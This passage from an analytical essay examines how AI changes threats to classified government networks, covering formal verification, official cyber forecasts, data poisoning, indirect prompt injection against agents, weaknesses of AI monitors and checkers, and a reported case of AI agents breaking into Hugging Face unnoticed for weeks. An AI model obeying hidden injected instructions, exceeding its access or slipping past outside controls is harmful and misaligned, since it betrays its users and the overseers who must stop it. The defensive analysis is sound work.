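This is stronger evidence than most failed attacks provide. DARPA let the testers skip the hardest step, getting inside, and there was a mathematical reason to expect them to fail after that. GAO's testers often got into other weapons by guessing passwords, in far less time. A cross-domain device has a similar job to Little Bird's computer, since it has to read untrusted files without letting a malicious one reach the protected side. A verified kernel could confine the program that reads the files, so that a flaw in that program wouldn't compromise the whole device.

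But the DARPA test in 2015 involved only six weeks of work by skilled people, a modest effort by current standards. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra, with dozens of AI helpers, found a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. There may be no flaws to find in the part of seL4 that the proof covers, but a model like that would have a better chance against everything around that part. Repeating the DARPA test with a current model would be informative and cost much less than the original.

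### Assumptions an attacker can look for

The proof of seL4 depends on the hardware behaving as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in common processors that let one program infer another's secrets from small differences in timing. A kernel can follow its specification on such a processor and still leak secrets. The seL4 confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. The proofs also depend on restricting devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, because such devices could bypass the kernel. The proofs don't cover altered chips or implants like the ones in the Moscow typewriters.

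The specification also has to describe what the designers want. If it allows a program to pass along any file with a valid "unclassified" label, the kernel will release a secret document that somebody has mislabeled, and the proof will still be correct. Specifications are much shorter than programs, so people can review them more carefully, but a computer can't determine what a defence ministry's policy should be.

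Configuration matters just as much, because the kernel keeps two programs apart only if the system's designers haven't given them a way to communicate. The designers must decide which partition controls the radio and which may send data to it, and a hurried engineer may add a connection to get the system working. The 2008 worm crossed an air gap because staff had good reasons to carry drives across it, and people who use a verified computer will find similar reasons to connect its partitions.

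No proof of this kind stops an authorised user, such as Chelsea Manning, from leaking documents. A proof could have caught the programming error that kept Juniper's second random-number generator from ever running, if someone had specified that it must run. Juniper's customers could not have learned from that proof who had chosen the constant in the first generator.

### Cheaper proofs

AI is making machine-checked proofs much easier to write. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from 12,504 formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, but on only 27% in Lean, where the model has to write more of it. On a related Dafny test that required only proofs, the best result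 rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these tasks were small functions, so the scores don't show that a model could verify an operating-system kernel.

Models had become much stronger by the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 35-year-old problem about waves, and by the next day had a version that Lean could check, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Translating a proof like that into Lean used to take people months or years. Software proofs tend to be longer, more repetitive and less deep than proofs in research mathematics, but machines don't tire, so this work should be easier for them than for people.

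AI's tendency to make things up does little harm when it writes proofs, because a proof checker automatically rejects faulty ones. A model can fail a thousand times and waste only computing time. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models, and that writing the specification will become the hard part.

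If AI cut the labour of verifying a system like seL4 from 20 person-years to two, a government could reasonably ask for proofs of the filters in its cross-domain devices and the software in its cipher machines. It could also ask for a new proof with every update, which might shorten the approvals that now leave known flaws open for months. AI would save less labour than it appears to if officials let the same model write the specification, because a model can correctly prove that software meets a weak specification without showing much about whether the software is secure.

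Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a 2026 experiment in which a colleague used Claude to build a version of zlib, a common compression library, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, then attacked the program with automated testing and AI. He found no memory errors in the verified code, but he did find one in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed was correct, and a way to crash an unverified part of the library.

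## Expert assessments of how AI changes the three failure modes

Governments rely on expert judgement to predict how many weeks an adversary will spend on one embassy, or which clerk it will try to recruit, because a proof about software doesn't cover these choices. Many of the experts have products to sell or budgets to defend, but some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### How the official forecasts have done

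Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes unusually precise forecasts. Its analysts can draw on classified intelligence, and they use terms with fixed probability ranges: "unlikely" means 25 to 35%, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. GCHQ also spies on foreign networks, so it has reason to withhold some of what it knows about attacking them.

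In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC expected sophisticated uses of AI to remain limited to well-resourced attackers for the next two years. That forecast held for almost the full period, until an apparently lone attacker began using Claude against nine Mexican government bodies in late December 2025.

NCSC published its next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. The table compares four of its judgements with what has happened since.

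| Judgement for the period to 2027 | NCSC's wording | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases attacks on known, unpatched flaws | Almost certain | Happened, for example with Artex |
| More states and other groups get AI hacking tools | Highly likely | Happened |
| Somebody develops fully automated, advanced attacks | Unlikely | Happened by accident, in OpenAI's tests |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences lag | Realistic possibility (40 to 50%) | Open |

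OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them, so NCSC's third forecast underestimated what was technically possible. But NCSC also wrote that skilled attackers would have to stay "in the loop", and no hostile state is publicly known to have handed an advanced operation to AI from start to finish. Even if one had, that would be only weak evidence against NCSC's forecasting, because it put the chance at around 30%.

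NCSC also thought that only highly capable states would soon get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations. A year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had a working attack on a previously unknown flaw, which they had probably found with AI. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. The attack required a valid password, and Google may have stopped the criminals before they used it. Google sells security services and promotes its own AI tools in the same publication, but it had little reason to invent a case that didn't involve its products.

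Other forecasts run to 2028, as does NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. In *NCSC annual review*, Constantin (2026) reports that the agency thinks it highly likely that by then China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations, and that someone will attack critical infrastructure with AI-powered ransomware. Neither forecast is settled yet, although the evidence about China already points towards the first. In June 2026 the agency forecast that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Artex suggests that this forecast is coming true early.

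The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, gave the shortest timeline. Its agencies warned in a joint statement on 22 June that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk over the coming months (summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs*, 2026). Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by 3 November experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in attacks that used them. The FBI's warning about Artex came ten days later. In December Peter Haigh published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the website of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

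These forecasts are mostly about companies and public services, so they don't apply directly to a classified network. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began through public-facing applications, remote services, phishing or misuse of valid accounts. A properly isolated network has no public-facing application or remote service for an outsider to attack, but valid accounts can still be misused because every cleared employee has one.

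### More operations from the same team

Suppose a hacking team has 100 weeks of labour and each operation takes 10 weeks, so it can reach 10 targets. If AI does 80 to 90% of the work, the share Anthropic estimated for the 2025 campaign, each operation needs only one or two weeks of human labour:

100 / (10 × 0.2) = 50 targets

100 / (10 × 0.1) = 100 targets

However, Anthropic's estimate covered only tactical work. Suppose that this takes six of the 10 weeks, and that people still spend the other four choosing targets, maintaining the tools and checking results. The team then reaches far fewer targets:

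100 / (4 + 6 × 0.2) ≈ 19 targets

100 / (4 + 6 × 0.1) ≈ 22 targets

Even if AI did all the tactical work, the team would reach only 25. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

The same limit applies to claims about speed. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which sells security training, estimates that AI can move through a network at least 47 times faster than people. He describes this as a conservative figure, reached by halving a range of 120 to 158, but half of that range is 60 to 79. Even if the estimate is right, attackers wouldn't steal 47 times as many secrets if a person still has to do the slowest part of the work.

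The slowest part of breaking into a high-assurance channel is often work done away from a computer, such as recruiting an insider. Suppose an operation against an isolated embassy network takes 10 weeks of hacking and 90 weeks of finding and recruiting someone to carry a drive inside. If AI does 80 to 90% of the hacking, the operation still takes 91 or 92 weeks, and a team that could manage one such operation without AI can still manage only one.

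Custom equipment causes similar delays. An AI model could have helped Soviet engineers design their typewriter implants, but someone would still have had to build the implants and get the typewriters away from their American owners for long enough to install them. An attacker who wants to study a military cipher machine first needs the machine or its software.

The arithmetic also leaves out the risk of detection. If each operation has a 2% chance of exposing the team's shared tools, the team has an 82% chance of completing 10 operations unexposed but a 13% chance of completing 100. This is partly why Joe Lin's warning about trading stealth for speed matters. A criminal may not mind exposure, since new tools are cheap, but an intelligence service that has spent two years recruiting an embassy clerk will care a great deal if a conspicuous operation nearby puts the embassy on alert.

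However, attackers can move the labour that AI saves on easy targets to hard ones. A team that used to spend 100 weeks on 10 ordinary operations might finish them in 20 weeks and have 80 left for an embassy. Hackers aren't necessarily good at recruiting human sources, but an intelligence service can change whom it hires over a few years. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, so the embassies and ministries whose communications states most want to read will probably remain their main targets. This shift of labour seems the most likely way for AI to endanger a well-isolated channel, and it would leave no trace of AI in the channel itself.

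AI can save defenders labour too. Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the world has far more defenders than attackers, but that defenders need the same automation as attackers. Defenders do outnumber attackers overall, though a small embassy may have only one technician. The witnesses also had commercial interests. When asked what the government should prioritise, Hansen proposed modernisation, and Eddie Zervigon, from the encryption company Quantum Xchange, proposed protecting data in transit.

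NCSC gives a better reason for optimism. Martin reports that it expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the network, can monitor and change it, and can decide what behaviour is acceptable. Ownership, monitoring and control over behaviour apply especially well to a classified network, which has known users, known machines and strict rules. Changing the network is harder, since repairs to approved systems can take months. NCSC also warned that defenders would lose the advantage without investment. It is receiving some of that investment, and its plans include a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

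Rob Joyce, the former NSA official, is more worried about how quickly people can act. According to Jamison, he compared the Hugging Face incident to the Morris worm, a program that disrupted thousands of computers in 1988, and said organisations may have to rethink how they patch systems that face the internet. OpenAI, whose models caused the incident, named Joyce as a security adviser in 2024, though his warning doesn't obviously serve the company's interests.

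### Can AI turn a small team into a state?

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published a scale of attackers' "operational capacity" in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024). The scale rates an operation by the resources behind it. The study was about the theft of AI models from companies, but the scale works for other targets.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
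|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for opportunities | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state service, ordinary operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top state service, highest priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

AI can plausibly move an attacker from level 2 to level 3. Ten people working for 20 weeks do 200 person-weeks of work. If AI does 80 to 90% of it, one or two people could do the rest in the same 20 weeks. The Mexican intrusions resembled this, although the victims were ordinary administrative systems. Dave Luber, who like Joyce used to lead cybersecurity at NSA, expects a similar change in attackers' tools. According to Jamison, he said that attacks on unknown flaws used to come mainly from states but that ransomware groups could gain more access to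 them. Google had described such a case three months earlier.

Moving from level 3 to level 4 is much harder. RAND's upper levels include human spies, physical operations, legal protection and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure. AI may let weaker groups carry out parts of a level 4 operation, but it doesn't give them these advantages. For example, the FSB could spy on embassies in Moscow through local internet providers because it is a Russian state agency, and a criminal with an excellent model has no comparable power over a provider.

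A high-assurance channel is supposed to withstand level 5 attackers, so in theory newcomers at level 3 shouldn't matter to it. But governments also protect some people and messages more cheaply, as the CIA did with its websites, because they assume only a few states would try to break in. Small countries may do this for whole embassies. These cheaper designs are now at greater risk. A top service that adds AI to its existing thousand people can also do more than RAND's highest level describes. Because RAND's scale is based on people and dollars, it will increasingly understate what attackers at each level can do.

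### Cheaper code analysis for attackers and inspectors

Inspectors can look for flaws before attackers do, which answers the usual argument that attackers have the advantage because they need only one flaw while inspectors must find them all. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* advises defenders to check their own code with AI and to consider using the best models to strengthen it before release.

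Suppose a product contains 100 flaws, and the maker uses a model to find 80 of them and fixes those. An attacker then searches the finished product with a model that also finds 80% of flaws. If the two models find flaws independently of each other, the attacker finds about 16 of the remaining 20. If the attacker uses the same model in the same way, most of the flaws it can find will already be fixed, so the attacker may find only one or two. The maker therefore benefits most when it searches with several different models, at least one of them as good as the attacker's.

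That favours inspectors of widely used commercial software, provided that customers install the fixes. Closed military equipment is different because secrecy keeps out most of the people who might have helped find its flaws, yet does little to stop an attacker who has captured a device. Thousands of researchers can use a model to search a web browser for flaws, but only the maker and a few government laboratories can examine a military cipher machine, and only with a model approved to handle classified code.

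For closed equipment, the balance depends on whether the few people who can inspect it do so. NSA has the staff, code and models to do this. Foreign customers have a harder time, as Crypto AG's did. AI could give a small country some of the codebreaking skill that Yugoslavia had in 1978, but only if the supplier hands over the design. With AI to help analyze the design, a buyer could reasonably make access to it a condition of purchase.

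AI tools also have suppliers. In a 2026 campaign that Google attributes to a group called TeamPCP, attackers targeting open-source software compromised AI software and then tried to move from it into victims' wider networks. Models are also harder to inspect than ordinary software. At the December hearing, the security investor Michael Coates cited research by the security company CrowdStrike on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Lee reports that 19% of the code DeepSeek wrote contained vulnerabilities, rising to 27.2% when the request mentioned Tibet. The behaviour could be a side effect of political training, so the finding doesn't show that anyone planted it. Either way, a government that used such a model to write software would get weaker code, and nobody could find the reason by reading the model's billions of internal numbers.

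Deliberate tampering is possible too. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size they tested. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and it is not yet known whether the same method could hide something subtler in a leading model.

### Recruitment, impersonation and surveillance of staff

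In October 2023 Ken McCallum, then head of the British security service MI5, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. A language model could write the messages, keep up the conversations in any language and help choose whom to approach. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen attackers ask models to work out who holds which position in the finance, security and personnel departments of large organisations. One attacker tried to identify the exact computer a valuable target used.

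Opening a conversation is the easy part of recruitment. Somebody still has to judge whether the recruit is genuine, pay them and collect the material without attracting attention. The KGB limited John Walker to about two deliveries a year, even though it had plenty of messages to read. Approaching many people also raises the risk of detection, since some of them will tell their security officers. AI will probably help most with finding the few people worth a patient approach by a human case officer.

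Impersonation can get secrets from people who do not intend to betray anyone. In July 2025 the State Department warned that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing, and had contacted at least three foreign ministers. The impostor used Signal, where users choose their own display names. On a classified network, an impostor would need a cleared person's account, so this threat is a reason to use high-assurance channels. An impostor with a convincing voice could still persuade an embassy technician by telephone to reset a password or read out a setting.

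AI could also help governments catch disloyal staff. Ordinary software counts downloads, while a language model could compare what people read with what their jobs require. Such a comparison might have flagged Jack Teixeira, whose work on computer systems gave him no reason for "deep dives" into intelligence. A model could also do the first check on each alert. If a department has 500 false alarms a month and the model correctly dismisses 90% of them, investigators have 50 left to check.

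But the model would have had no data to analyze when Michael Schena photographed his screen, and it might classify the one real spy as harmless along with the 450 innocent people. It would also need records of almost everything everyone did. A foreign service that gained access to it would learn which employees were under suspicion, much as stolen FBI call records can reveal which spies the bureau is watching. An AI monitor would therefore need to be monitored, as did the insider-threat division where Nathan Laatsch worked.

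### AI agents with accounts on government networks

AI models already run on classified networks. In May 2024, Microsoft said it had put a version of GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. That version could read files but not learn from them. In June 2025, Anthropic announced models for national security customers and said agencies were already using them in classified environments. In February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Parts of NSA were using Mythos 5 until the White House restricted it. Britain has tested leading models on live government networks in Project DROMOS. According to Martin, the models found "hundreds of potential security issues", but his account doesn't mention classified networks.

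The public announcements contain little about what these models may do without a person's approval, which matters more than how many models there are. A model that answers questions about a document can mislead its user, but an agent that can open files, send messages and change settings has the powers of an employee, and sometimes those of an administrator like Edward Snowden.

An adversary can subvert an AI agent without bribery by hiding instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. This attack, called "indirect prompt injection", works because the agent can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text it is only supposed to read. In 2025 the NCSC listed it among the methods that could give attackers access to wider systems. A month later, the security firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft's office assistant leak a user's data.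 Microsoft had fixed the flaw by then.

On an air-gapped network, the hidden instructions could arrive in an open-source report that staff had properly carried across. A one-way data diode would block the stolen information from getting out. But agents that draft summaries for release are part of an approved route out, and a reviewer might not notice one extra fact in a long document.

Copies of an agent also tend to fail together. If two independent checkers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving a malicious request, the chance that both approve it is 1 in a million. Two copies of the same model will often make the same mistake on the same request, so the chance that both approve it may stay close to 1 in 1,000. Replacing both people in two-person control with copies of the same model would therefore remove most of the protection that the second check provides.

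Microsoft warned in November 2025 that some workplace agents "may become double agents" (*Beware of double agents*, 2025). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, went further in October 2026, arguing that companies should treat every advanced model as an insider risk, because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control (Constantin, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, 2026). In his view, the limits on what a model can reach should therefore sit outside the model, no model should check its own work, every significant action should leave a tamper-proof record, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model partway through a task.

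Nadella was writing about companies, but most of this is close to what classified networks already require of people. His call to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" also suits Microsoft, because it would leave much of that authority in the identity, logging and cloud services that Microsoft sells and that would enforce the limits. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) describes Nadella as one of several executives who were warning customers in July about the AI laboratories' growing influence. The argument is still sound, and Microsoft's failure to explain how Storm-0558 got its signing key is a good reason to apply it to Microsoft as well.

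An agent is useful largely because it can reach many systems, so officials will face the same pressure to widen its access that put 250,000 diplomatic cables within Chelsea Manning's reach. But if they limit its access strictly, an agent on a classified network might be little more useful than a search engine.

Outside controls are also software, and a capable model may find a flaw in them, as OpenAI's agents did with their package server. Nadella also wants models to show their reasoning, but he concedes that nobody knows how to make the stated reasoning reliably faithful. An emergency brake works only if somebody knows when to use it, and although OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, its leaders took weeks to realise what the agents were doing.
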